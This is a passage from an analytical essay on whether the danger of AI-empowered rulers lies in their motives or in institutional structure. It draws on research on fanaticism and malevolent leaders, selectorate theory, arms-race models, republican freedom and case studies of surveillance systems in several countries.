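Lewis was less convincing when he claimed that it would be better to live under robber barons. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo mainly for profit, and millions of people died. Unlike a greedy ruler, one who really cares about people has a reason to stop when they are suffering. The danger Lewis described is greatest when the ruler cares about what people could become and gives little weight to how they feel now.

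### Blame, prediction and persuasion

A ruler's sincerity bears on three separate questions, and it can matter a great deal for one and hardly at all for another.

We usually blame people less for harm that they honestly failed to foresee. Ignorance is a weaker excuse when they are responsible for it, like a driver who never has the brakes checked. Stalin built the system that fed him false conspiracies, and Chen's administration punished officials who doubted its policy. Both men also knew the basic facts, since Stalin knew that people were being shot and Chen knew that people were being locked up. Similarly, under international law, someone can be guilty of crimes against humanity without hating the victims, if they knew that their acts were part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

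A ruler's sincere beliefs help predict what the ruler will do, but their content matters more than their sincerity. A sincere democrat will leave office after losing an election, while a ruler who sincerely believes that millions of people are infected with dangerous ideas will keep looking for signs of infection. The absence of attacks may not change this ruler's mind, because the ruler can take it as proof that the policy is working. Zenz describes a five-year plan that was supposed to bring Xinjiang "comprehensive stability" by 2021. In 2022 the regional government still called the struggle to keep order "grim and complex", and although some detainees had gone home, courts had given many others long prison terms.

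Evidence can, at least in principle, persuade a ruler who sincerely believes he is acting rightly, while a cynical ruler already knows the official reasons are false and will respond only to rewards and threats. Julius Nyerere of Tanzania is a hopeful example. In the 1970s his government forced millions of people to move into collective villages, and he defended one-party rule for decades. He later admitted some of the mistakes, gave up the presidency voluntarily, and in 1990 encouraged Tanzanians to consider allowing other parties.

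But evidence can persuade a ruler only if it comes from someone he is willing to believe. Xi had told officials in 2014 to expect "hostile forces" to malign Xinjiang's image, so foreign criticism would only have confirmed what he had said. When the leaked papers came out in 2019, the foreign ministry promised that China would "never be soft" in Xinjiang, as Channels TV's *China Defends Xinjiang Crackdown After Massive Document Leak* (2019) reports. A party official who had spent his career in the region might have had a better chance of persuading Xi, but the party had punished Wang, one such official, as a warning to others.

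## The case for judging the risk by motives

If a ruler's beliefs determine which evidence he will accept, they might also be the best guide to what he would do with powerful AI. On this view, the governments to fear are those whose rulers want something terrible. These rulers include fanatics, who think terrible things are right, and sadists, who enjoy them. A ruler with the same technology but decent aims would be much less dangerous.

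### Capability times intent

Defence analysts often sum up this way of thinking in a formula. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper on disarmament by the American political scientist J. David Singer:

$$\text{threat perception} = \text{estimated capability} \times \text{estimated intent}$$

Because the threat is the product of capability and hostile intent, it disappears if either falls to zero. Singer wanted to reduce capability by putting the superpowers' weapons in the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough notes that the Cold War threat ended instead because the hostile intent disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed. The missiles remained. Russia still has thousands of nuclear warheads, and other governments have become afraid of them again since Vladimir Putin began making nuclear threats.

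If two governments have equal capability, any difference in the threat has to come from intent. Intent can even outweigh capability. Britain has more nuclear warheads than North Korea, but few Americans worry about Britain's.

Suppose two governments buy the same cameras, language models and drones, but on a scale from 0 to 1, one has a hostile intent of 0.1 and the other 0.6. If threat is intent multiplied by capability, the second government is always six times as threatening, and the difference between the two threats is 0.5 times their shared capability. If AI makes both governments ten times as capable, that difference also grows tenfold. This is the simplest reason to think motives will matter more as AI improves.

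The formula treats capability and intent alike, so it is just as good a reason to worry about capability. It also covers only deliberate harm, so a government that starved its own people through incompetence would have an intent of zero and count as no threat.

### Fanaticism and the worst atrocities

The most detailed argument that intent matters is *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and several co-authors. They define fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and are willing to use any means. The certainty usually comes from believing that some book, leader or party is infallible. The Khmer Rouge, Pol Pot's movement in Cambodia, had a slogan that the organization "cannot make mistakes".

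Fanatics are so dangerous because they combine all three traits. A Nazi who thought his racial theories were only probably true might change his mind, and someone who hates a group but refuses to use violence can do that group much less harm. Strong moral conviction is not enough to make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King had radical views for his time, but he was open to evidence, looked for allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

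Althaus and his co-authors counted 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and 266 million in total. The ten deadliest killed 181 million, or 68% of the total. In their judgment, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the killings under Stalin and Mao, and the Second World War, which they split into three entries. The two exceptions are King Leopold's Congo, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, which came mainly from rivalry between great powers.

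They also classified the perpetrators of the episodes that killed more than 500,000 people. Fanatical actors were responsible for 69% of the deaths and non-fanatical actors for 16%, which leaves about 15% in neither group. By type of government, totalitarian regimes were responsible for 60%, authoritarian ones for 30% and democracies for less than 3%.

Because a few episodes account for so many of the deaths, learning that a ruler isn't malicious may be more reassuring than it seems. In the earlier example of a hundred rulers, ruling out malice lowered the chance of an atrocity only from 24% to 20%. But if each of the five malicious rulers' atrocities kills ten times as many people as each of the other 19, ruling out malice lowers expected deaths by 71%. The same arithmetic applies to fanatics.

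### How far to trust the count

The authors say that they aren't historians and that many of their classifications are debatable. They checked some of their choices and found that adjusting the death tolls for world population would probably put the Napoleonic Wars in the top ten and reduce the number of fanatical entries from eight to seven. Whether the Second World War counts as one event or three, that war, Stalin, Mao and the Taiping Rebellion together almost certainly killed more than 100 million people, so the main finding holds for most ways of drawing up the list.

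Deciding what counts as fanaticism is harder. The essay suggests that fanaticism partly drove even its two exceptions, in the form of colonial racism in the Congo and fervent nationalism in the First World War. If racism or nationalism is enough, almost all modern wars would qualify, and saying that fanaticism drove most of them would mean little.

The same problem came up in the online discussion of the essay. A reader pointed out that the United States had supported the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66 while presenting liberal democracy as a path to freedom. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism drove the killings, and that the United States had betrayed its liberal principles by supporting them. Another reader objected that Marxists excuse communist atrocities in the same way. The co-author answered that democracies have to hide such crimes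 from their own legislatures and voters, and that a free press, courts and elections help to expose and correct them, while a ruling communist party abolishes those safeguards by design. This is a good defence of democracy, but it relies on checks on power rather than on the motives of the people in office.

The count also excludes unintended famines, such as those in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the one caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. Adding the Indian and Chinese famines would reduce the fanatical share of deaths from 69% to about 56%, or to 66% if the Great Leap Forward counts as fanatical, as one of the authors thinks it should.

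One critic called the study's reasoning circular, because it counts only deliberate killing and then finds that people with murderous beliefs did most of it. The author replied that people also kill deliberately for strategy, resources or personal glory, so the result could have been different. That is correct, but leaving out unintended deaths still makes motives look more important, because careless and badly informed governments kill mostly by accident.

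It is even harder to separate fanaticism from unchecked power. The essay's totals imply the following division of deaths, in millions:

| | Fanatical | Not classed as fanatical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 138 | 15 | 153 |
| Everyone else | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Total | 174 | 79 | 253 |

More than half of all deaths are in the top left cell, where both causes were present. We can't tell from the other cells which cause matters more, because their death counts also depend on how many regimes of each kind there were. For example, there may have been too few totalitarian regimes without a fanatical ideology for many people to have died under them.

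Althaus and his co-authors reply that fanaticism usually comes first. Hitler set out his racial theories and advocated violence in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power, and Lenin called for a "war of extermination" in 1906. Someone who thinks a large part of the population is evil can't let those people vote or organize, so fanatics who win power tend to build totalitarian states. The dates support this argument, but many other people in the 1920s had views as violent as Hitler's and never governed. Singer's formula predicts the pattern in the table, where most of the deaths occurred where intent and capability were both high.

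### Malevolent leaders

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, look at rulers' personalities instead of their beliefs. They use "malevolent" for people who score very high on at least some of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating others for one's own ends, with little concern for morality.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration.
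- Psychopathy: callousness and impulsiveness, with little guilt or empathy.
- Sadism: taking pleasure in other people's pain.

After the failed attempt to assassinate him in 1944, Hitler had plotters hanged with piano wire and the executions filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, he loved the film and had it shown repeatedly. The repeated showings are hard to explain as a way of keeping power.

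Baumeister thought that sadism accounts for only a small part of evil, but even if it is rare in the population, it could be fairly common among dictators. Althaus and Baumann argue that people with traits like sadism may be overrepresented among political leaders, because such traits often come with an obsession with power and can help a person get it.

The best evidence that personality makes a difference is that some autocrats have behaved much better than others. Althaus and Baumann mention Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew, and Juan Carlos I of Spain, who inherited Franco's powers and helped replace the dictatorship with a democracy. If unchecked power alone explained how autocrats behave, these rulers should have been more like Stalin. The comparison is suggestive, but the examples are hand-picked, and the rulers' circumstances differed as well as their personalities. Gorbachev, for example,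 led a party whose senior members had removed one of his predecessors and could have tried to remove him.

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge weaknesses in their case. Historians may notice signs of a dark personality more readily in a leader who caused a disaster. Political instability or extremist ideology might also explain the atrocities better than the leader's character. They call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as arms races and corruption, fairly weak.

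A ruler can be both malevolent and fanatical. *What is malevolence?* points out that dark traits are compatible with moral convictions, so Hitler could have both believed in his cause and enjoyed cruelty. An ideology can also give a malevolent leader millions of followers who would die for him and don't see what he is like, which he could never get through force of personality alone.

### Why conviction can be worse than greed

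A greedy ruler is often open to a deal. After a long international campaign against his rule, Leopold gave up the Congo to the Belgian state in 1908 under an agreement that included a large payment to him. His greed had already led to millions of deaths, but it also gave other people something to bargain with.

A simple model shows why this is harder with a fanatic. Suppose two governments claim the same territory, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. War is then worth 40% of the territory to each government (50% minus 10%). Each would prefer any division that gives it more than 40% to fighting, so many deals are possible, from 41–59 to 59–41.

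Now suppose one government thinks the land is holy and that giving up any of it would be a betrayal. A partial share is worth nothing to this government, so it prefers the 40% it can expect from fighting. The other side would never give up more than 60% to avoid a war. No division satisfies both, even though war would cost each side as much as before.

Psychologists use the term "sacred value" for a value that someone refuses to trade for anything else. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites research showing that attempts to bargain over such values can easily backfire, because the offer itself is offensive. Religious extremists on both sides of the Arab–Israeli conflict have killed their own leaders for compromising. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, thought Rabin had no right to give up land that God had promised to the Jews.

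Fanatics also have trouble making promises that anyone will believe. A government that thinks its neighbours are evil can make credible threats against them, but its neighbours would be unwise to rely on its offers of peace. Stalin signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler in 1939, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later.

A fanatical ruler's mistakes are also hard to correct. A greedy ruler loses money when a policy fails, so he has a reason to find out why. A fanatic may treat the person who reports the failure as a traitor. To admit the mistake, he would also have to admit that people had been killed for nothing, which would be painful even for someone with an ordinary conscience.

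The same rigidity makes fanatics worse at getting and keeping power. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best scientists, and its hostility to "Jewish physics" contributed to the failure of its nuclear programme. Fanatics also struggle to keep allies because they regard most potential allies as heretics. By the essay's count, fanatical ideologies clearly govern only three authoritarian states (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output.

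China is a harder case for the theory. The essay describes its government as authoritarian and concerned with ideological conformity, but also as pragmatic and far from truly fanatical. That description is reasonable, yet the same leadership oversaw the detention of up to a million people in Xinjiang. Anyone who had judged the danger to Uyghurs in 2015 by asking whether fanatics ruled China would probably have underestimated it. Deaths are also a poor measure of what happened there. The essay acknowledges this limitation, giving North Korea as an example of a country where the death toll understates the suffering.

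### What is left when technology removes accidents

Althaus and his co-authors care about deliberate killing mainly because it is evidence of terminal values, the things someone wants for their own sake. Most people who have died since 1800 died of disease, hunger or old age, and those deaths are almost no evidence of what anyone wanted. Technology has already greatly reduced deaths from infection and starvation. If it continues to advance, people will control more of what happens, and what happens will increasingly depend on what the most powerful of them want.

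Suppose that 95% of the harm in the world is accidental and 5% is deliberate. If technology removes 99% of the accidental harm and none of the deliberate harm, 84% of the remaining harm will be deliberate. The total would still be much smaller than before, unless someone used the technology to do more deliberate harm, which is the fear behind this argument.

This argument has to account for a third kind of harm, which nobody wants but powerful people don't bother to prevent. A reader gave the example of wild animal suffering, which is vast and has little to do with ideology. One author replied that people who cause or tolerate suffering as a by-product should be willing to end it once that becomes easy, or in exchange for something, whereas someone who wants the suffering will refuse.

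The reply is only partly convincing when applied to dictators. A selfish ruler who tortures opponents to stay in power might stop once machines protected him, because he would no longer gain anything from torture. But a ruler who lived off automated factories would gain nothing from feeding his subjects either. Even if food were very cheap, he would have to care about them at least a little to provide it. A great many people could therefore die from their ruler's indifference, even if he were not a fanatic.

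Some people seem to want others to suffer for its own sake. A survey of adults in six countries had 1,084 respondents after quality checks. One question was whether we should create hell, if it didn't exist, to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11% to 14% of respondents agreed and gave consistent answers to two further questions, which included saying that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19% to 25% did.

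These percentages are unreliable. The questions were strange and hypothetical, people who answer online surveys for money often hurry, and only 13% of the Pakistani participants passed the checks. Agreeing with a sentence is also very different from torturing people. Still, the true figures would have to be vastly lower before it would be safe to assume that no future ruler will think this way.

### Obedient AI and a fanatical user

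A dictator has to worry that his AI systems might disobey him. Much AI alignment research tries to solve this problem by making systems that reliably do what their users want. If the user is a fanatic, solving it makes things worse. In the essay's words, an AI aligned with Stalin "probably won't usher in utopia".

One proposed solution is to build AI that does what its user would want after learning more and thinking longer. Many people might become kinder this way, but someone who thinks doubt is a sin is less likely to. The essay describes a hypothetical leader of a theocracy who gets such a system in 2040, after having thousands of people tortured and executed. If he could become the person he most wishes to be, he might choose to be more devout and less merciful. A system that tried to protect his feelings might also keep him from discovering that his life's work was a series of pointless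 crimes.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky once suggested that building an AI that understands anyone's values would be so difficult that terrorists capable of it might have had to become intellectually humble along the way. They might then have the sense not to write their own commandments into it. One reply is that fanatics could steal the technology or adapt someone else's. This seems right, since past fanatical regimes acquired rockets and nuclear weapons without becoming any humbler.

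Developers could instead train AI to follow principles that no user can override, such as refusing to help with mass killing. According to the paper, this is safer, but how safe depends on who chooses the principles. A fanatical government that trained its own models could take those principles from its holy book.

### Reading a ruler's intentions

Judging governments by their motives is useful only if outsiders can discover those motives. *Deterrence and Perception* observes that it is generally easier to judge what would count as harm than to estimate whether someone will carry out a threat. With AI, too, a foreign government can count data centres and drones, but it has to guess what a ruler will do with them.

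Fanatics' intentions may be easier to identify than those of other dangerous rulers, because fanatics often announce what they want. Hitler had published his views 13 years before the Munich agreement of 1938, but too few people believed that he meant them, and much of Europe celebrated the agreement as a guarantee of peace.

Malevolent rulers are harder to identify. Althaus and Baumann think that the most dangerous people are those with enough charm and self-control to hide what they are like, and many dictators have successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries. Such people rarely commit ordinary crimes or seek treatment, so psychologists know little about them. The usual tests rely on interviews and questionnaires, in which an intelligent person can lie, so Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests that people cannot cheat. The later essay on fanaticism is more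 pessimistic. It describes most existing measures as almost useless for screening leaders, and calls it unlikely that governments or AI companies would reject a strong candidate because of a test result.

Even a perfect test would describe only the current ruler. If each new ruler had a 5% chance of being a fanatic or a sadist, the chance of getting at least one in ten successions would be about 40%. Khrushchev inherited Stalin's secret police and killed far fewer people with it, but a cruel ruler can just as easily succeed a mild one, and he would inherit all of his predecessor's cameras and drones.

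## The case for judging the risk by structure

Some researchers judge a government by what its institutions would let any ruler do with cameras and drones, because this equipment usually outlasts the ruler who bought it. On this view, the danger would fall only a little if the ruler's intentions improved.

### Misuse, accident and structure

People often divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that someone uses AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. An accident means that an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this division describes only the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which covers how technology changes people's situations and how those situations affect what people do with the technology.

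One of their examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected the victim in time to stop, although early commentators blamed its vision system, which would have made the crash a simple accident. It didn't stop because engineers had switched off its emergency brake, fearing that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing their unit. More careful engineers might have helped, but the next team would have faced the same pressure.

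This suggests asking whether the risk would remain if one actor had behaved differently. If it would, the cause is probably structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

Surveillance companies are often replaceable in this way. Flock Safety is an American company whose roadside cameras record the number plates of passing cars. Dozens of American cities have cancelled their contracts with it, but Diaz (2026), in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, reports that some are switching to rivals that privacy experts consider no better. Moscow had four suppliers of face recognition. If four companies each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to sell, the police would have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one seller. If one refused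 on principle, the chance would still be 99.2%.

The test gives a different answer when nobody else would have done the same thing. In 1984 the essayist Milton Himmelfarb published the article "No Hitler, No Holocaust", and many historians agree that the genocide would probably not have happened without Hitler. So the test doesn't show that every risk from a dictator is structural. People who favour the structural view need reasons to think that most rulers in the same position would do similar things.

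### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory gives one such reason. It assumes that leaders want to stay in power, and explains their policies by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader and some chance of sharing in the rewards. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs.

Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on keeping supporters happy. If he needs only 1,000 of them, he can give each $1 million. If he needs five million, he can give each only $200, and it makes more sense to spend the money on something like clean water, which might be worth $500 to every resident. A ruler who needs that many supporters provides clean water whether or not he cares about anyone's health.

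A small coalition is also more loyal. If a rival needs only 1,000 supporters and can pick them from a selectorate of ten million, one of the ruler's supporters who helps the rival take power has little chance of being among the 1,000. The ruler can therefore pay supporters less than the billion and spend the rest on palaces, pet projects or police.

Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, applies selectorate theory to Leopold II, who ruled two countries at once. He became king of Belgium in 1865 and personally owned the Congo from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he inherited a constitution that made him depend on fairly broad support, and he backed policies that improved people's lives. In the Congo he needed very few supporters, and he ran a brutal tyranny. His personality was the same in both places, so it can't explain the difference.

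Racism might explain Leopold's cruelty in the Congo, since he may have cared less about Africans. Bueno de Mesquita responds by comparing him with Mobutu Sese Seko, a Congolese dictator who later ruled the country. Mobutu also depended on a small coalition and looted the state. This makes racism a less complete explanation, though it could still have made Leopold crueller.

The comparison holds the ruler fixed and changes the institutions, so it can't show what a kinder man would have done in the Congo. Bueno de Mesquita writes that when leaders need a large coalition, it "probably does not matter" whether they are truly civic-minded, because they have to act as if they were. But he accepts that a ruler with a small coalition can spend the spare money on good works, and gives Lee Kuan Yew and Deng Xiaoping as examples. The theory therefore implies that motives matter most where power is least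 checked, which supports the case for considering a government's intentions. He adds that few autocrats seem to be civic-minded, and that most of those who are have bad ideas about how to help.

The theory also gives a reason to distrust an autocrat's early good behaviour. Autocrats are more likely than democratic leaders to lose power in their first two years, but less likely afterwards. A new autocrat therefore has an incentive to govern like a democrat until his position is secure.

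The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. The political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of its findings about coalition size do not hold once one controls properly for democracy. If they are right, some other feature of democracy explains those findings, but the explanation would still lie in institutions.

AI could shrink the coalition a ruler depends on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives the example of "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Bueno de Mesquita finds that rulers with plenty of natural resources are especially likely to narrow their coalition when threatened. A ruler with automated factories and police would be in much the same position, even if he had bought them for good reasons.

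### Rivalry between states

Competition can push a decent government in the same direction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the weapons' speed put the United States at a disadvantage. His position sounds restrained, but an adversary may be reasoning the same way.

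Imagine a government with no wish to attack anyone. It values a world where neither it nor its neighbour has such weapons at 3. If both have them, the value is 2. If only this government has them, the value is 2.5, since the weapons are expensive and might malfunction. If only the neighbour has them, the value is 0. Let $p$ be the chance that the neighbour builds them. Building is then the better choice when

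$$2.5(1-p) + 2p > 3(1-p)$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above 20%. A peaceful government that is 75% sure of its neighbour's restraint will build the weapons anyway. The neighbour will see the factories and become more worried too, so two peaceful governments can end up in an arms race that neither wanted.

Motives still make some difference. An aggressive government might assign a payoff of 4 to being the only one with the weapons, and it would then build them whatever it expected its neighbour to do. But a peaceful government can't easily check whether its neighbour is peaceful, so it has to prepare for an aggressive one.

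The result also affects people at home. An army that replaces soldiers with machines to keep up with a foreign rival loses the soldiers who might have refused to fire on a crowd, whether or not anyone wants that outcome.

### Confident planners

Rulers can also do great harm by mistake. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott asked why so many large schemes to improve people's lives had ended in disaster. He thought the worst disasters combined four conditions. The state makes society "legible" by reducing it to maps, registers and standard categories. Its leaders are extremely confident that they can redesign society scientifically. They have the power to force their plans through, and society is too weak to resist.

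Scott opens with the German foresters who, in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew very well. Later ones often grew badly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood, which kept the soil healthy but didn't appear in their tables. People who lived near the forest knew much more about it, but their knowledge was hard to write down in a form officials could use.

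China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, is the deadliest case of this kind. Bueno de Mesquita counts Mao among the rulers who seem to have wanted to help the poor. The party merged farms into huge communes, sent peasants to make steel in backyard furnaces, and ordered farmers to plant seedlings too close together.

Local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, when the true figure was about 200 million. The exaggeration led to famine because the state calculated its share from the reported harvest. If a village grew 100 tonnes and the state took 30%, an accurate report would leave the villagers 70 tonnes. If their leader reported 200 tonnes, the state would take 60 and leave them 40.

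A free press or an opposition party would probably have exposed the false figures. The economist Amartya Sen argued that this is why democratic India has had no comparable famine since independence. But democracy does less about slower kinds of deprivation. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate caused more deaths every eight years than China's famine did.

AI could remove part of the problem, because software can estimate a harvest from satellite pictures, which would make it much harder for a village leader to report a false figure. But Mao also rejected accurate information. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him about the exaggerated reports and other failures. Mao denounced him and removed him from office, and the party punished many officials who had expressed similar doubts. The famine was at its worst the following year, 1960. An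 accurate satellite estimate would have been useful only to a leader willing to look at it, or to people who could have forced him to.

### The next ruler

Even a modest risk at each succession adds up. If each new ruler has a chance $p$ of being malign, the chance that at least one of $n$ rulers is malign is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each ruler has an independent 10% chance ($p$) of being untrustworthy, the chance that at least one of ten rulers will be is 65%. A country that builds powerful tools of repression because it trusts its present ruler will therefore, more likely than not, eventually hand them to someone it shouldn't trust.

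The formula assumes that each ruler's character is independent of the others', which is often false. If every ruler picked a successor exactly like himself, the chance would stay at 10%. The chance also changes if some countries are safer than others. If half of all countries have no risk of a malign ruler and the other half have a 20% risk with each new ruler, the average is still 10%, but the chance that a randomly chosen country gets at least one malign ruler among ten rulers falls to about 45%, which is still high.

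By the same arithmetic, democracies should get malign leaders sooner than dictatorships, because they change leaders more often. Their advantage is that voters, courts and colleagues can restrain or remove such a leader. The calculation therefore supports checks on power, but not keeping a good ruler in office longer.

Invaders can inherit the tools as well. Dutch municipal registers recorded people's religion before Germany invaded in 1940, and the occupiers used them to find Jews. The officials who had recorded religion in peacetime had no say in who would later use the records. About three quarters of Dutch Jews died, compared with about a quarter of the Jews in France, though historians give several other reasons for the gap, such as the type of occupation government.

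The argument reverses if a ruler has no successors, either because he used AI to make his rule permanent or because he left a faithful AI system in charge. The chance of a malign regime would then stay at 10% instead of rising to 65%, but nobody could correct a regime that turned out to be malign. The values of whoever entrenches a regime therefore matter more the closer it comes to being permanent.

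### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to unchecked power regardless of how the ruler is likely to use it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. Pettit argues that the slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and would answer to nobody. He therefore defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power, rather than as the absence of interference.

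A dominated person has to behave differently. A slave watches the master's mood, flatters him and avoids requests that might annoy him. Someone who knows that the police can read every message may write more carefully, even under a government that has never arrested anyone for one. Laws and taxes interfere with people too, but Pettit doesn't count them as domination if the people subject to them can effectively control the government that imposes them.

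Critics reply that domination matters only because it makes interference more likely. The philosopher Matthew Kramer imagined a gentle giant who could easily enslave a nearby village but has no wish to and lives quietly by himself. It is hard to see how he makes the villagers less free. A reasonable answer is that real villagers could never be sure the giant would leave them alone, and would have to plan around him. That answer rests mostly on the villagers' uncertainty, which brings the argument closer to a prediction about what rulers will do.

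Another problem, raised by Thomas Simpson in 2017, is that in any society enough people acting together could dominate everyone else, so nobody could be completely free in Pettit's sense. This suggests treating non-domination as a matter of degree. By that standard, a ruler who needs 50,000 willing soldiers dominates people less than one who needs none.

Even if Pettit is right, a kind master is far better than a cruel one. His argument shows that a benevolent ruler with total surveillance wrongs people now, but not that such a ruler is as likely as a fanatic to kill them.

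### The same tools in democracies

If structure matters more than a government's character, some of the same problems should appear in democracies. Sania and colleagues looked for them in six systems at ten stages, from the first idea through procurement, testing and oversight to each system's present state. They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between types of government, but found no clear pattern of that kind.

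| System | Where | Use | Main weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reading number plates | Officers give vague reasons for searches, so audits catch little |
| Face recognition vans | Britain | Finding wanted people | Operators have wide discretion, and procedures vary |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | In tests, it wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants |
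| Lavender | Israel, used in Gaza | Recommending military targets | About 10% of identifications were wrong, and checks were brief |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Flagging people for investigation | It pools data from all areas of life and targets an ethnic group |
| Sfera | Moscow, Russia | Payment and face recognition | The law on biometric data exempts the police |

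One recurring weakness is that the police in China, Russia and Britain use data that other parts of the government collected for other purposes. Another is that human review can be a formality. Israel's military says that analysts verify Lavender's recommendations, but according to investigative reports, they spent about 20 seconds on each and checked only that the target was male.

Centralized systems such as those in Moscow and Xinjiang are hard to control because the executive runs them and few other institutions can stop the executive. By contrast, police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations all use Flock's cameras, so it is unclear who is responsible when someone abuses them. Some local police have shared the data informally with federal agencies, which lets the agencies get around state laws.

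The governments also differed, mostly in how much outsiders could find out. Independent evaluators tested the systems in Amsterdam and Britain. Less is publicly known about oversight and safeguards in China and Russia, and about Lavender. Amsterdam's officials could also justify ending SlimmeCheck with test results showing that it had performed worse than the existing process.

The comparison is too limited to show that the type of government doesn't matter. A welfare form and a bombing campaign have little in common, and the researchers relied on English-language sources. More importantly, they looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain them to later research. A study designed this way will find the warning signs in a democracy but may miss the courts and newspapers that prevent the worst abuses.

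Lavender is also an awkward example of surveillance in a democracy, because the people in Gaza whom it assessed can't vote in Israeli elections. In selectorate theory, they are outside the selectorate, so Israel's leaders don't need their support.

Events since the study was published in June 2026 show how a democracy can respond. ABC News' *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (2026) reports that authorities accused a Kentucky officer of using Flock cameras to track his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times. Protests spread across the country. A campaign group quoted in TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) counted 90 cities and counties that ended their contracts in August alone. Flock now keeps data for seven days by default, down from 30. Even so, about 135,000 plate-reading cameras remain in the United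 States, and Flock made four fifths of them.

Britain is expanding face recognition and regulating it at the same time. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office announced a law limiting its use and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using it. The government is also paying to triple the number of face recognition vans. The country's surveillance commissioner pointed out in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that the watchdog's powers and budget are still unclear.

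These cases also support an objection to the structural view. British vans and Moscow's cameras work in much the same way, but a pilot in south London led to the arrest of people wanted for rape and kidnapping, while Moscow's police also used theirs to stop peaceful protesters. Similar tools do very different harm under different governments, which is a good argument against judging a government by its technology alone. The argument is weaker against a view that includes elections and courts, because Britain and Russia differ in those as well as in their leaders' intentions.

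### Institutions, motives and blame

The people who make institutions also have motives. Leopold inherited Belgium's constitution, but he designed the Congo's government himself so that he would need hardly anyone's consent. Selectorate theory predicts that any leader who is free to choose will do the same. Juan Carlos of Spain is a counterexample, because he gave up the powers he had inherited from Franco. He was under pressure to reform, but a different king might have resisted. Motives may therefore matter most when someone is founding or dismantling a system, and institutions may matter more once the system is running.

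This makes it hard to say how much of the risk is structural. If an atrocity needs both a cruel ruler and an absence of checks, preventing either would prevent the atrocity, so it makes no sense to assign half the risk to each. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, recommends treating structure as a perspective on any risk. Misuse and accidents can have structural causes too, as the Uber crash did.

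In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) gives a different reason for disliking the usual labels. He argues that "accident" excuses people who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the disaster. In his view, most of the risk of an AI catastrophe is structural, because fairly selfish people will accept some danger to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that "structural" sounds even more like nobody's fault, and Krueger conceded that this was a good point.

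Shah's worry applies to dictators. A police chief might be right in saying that any other chief would have bought the same cameras, but if ten people are each willing to commit a crime, the one who commits it is still guilty. Whether someone else would have done it matters for preventing the next crime, but has little bearing on how much to blame him.

The law has finer categories than "misuse" and "accident". A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five: intending a harm, knowing it will be a side effect, knowing it might be, failing to foresee it when one should have, and having no way to foresee it. Mao's category changed during the famine. In 1958 he may only have failed to foresee starvation that he should have foreseen. After Peng's letter in July 1959, he knew there was a serious chance that his policies were starving people, and he renewed the campaign anyway.

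## Safeguards that do and do not depend on a government's goodwill

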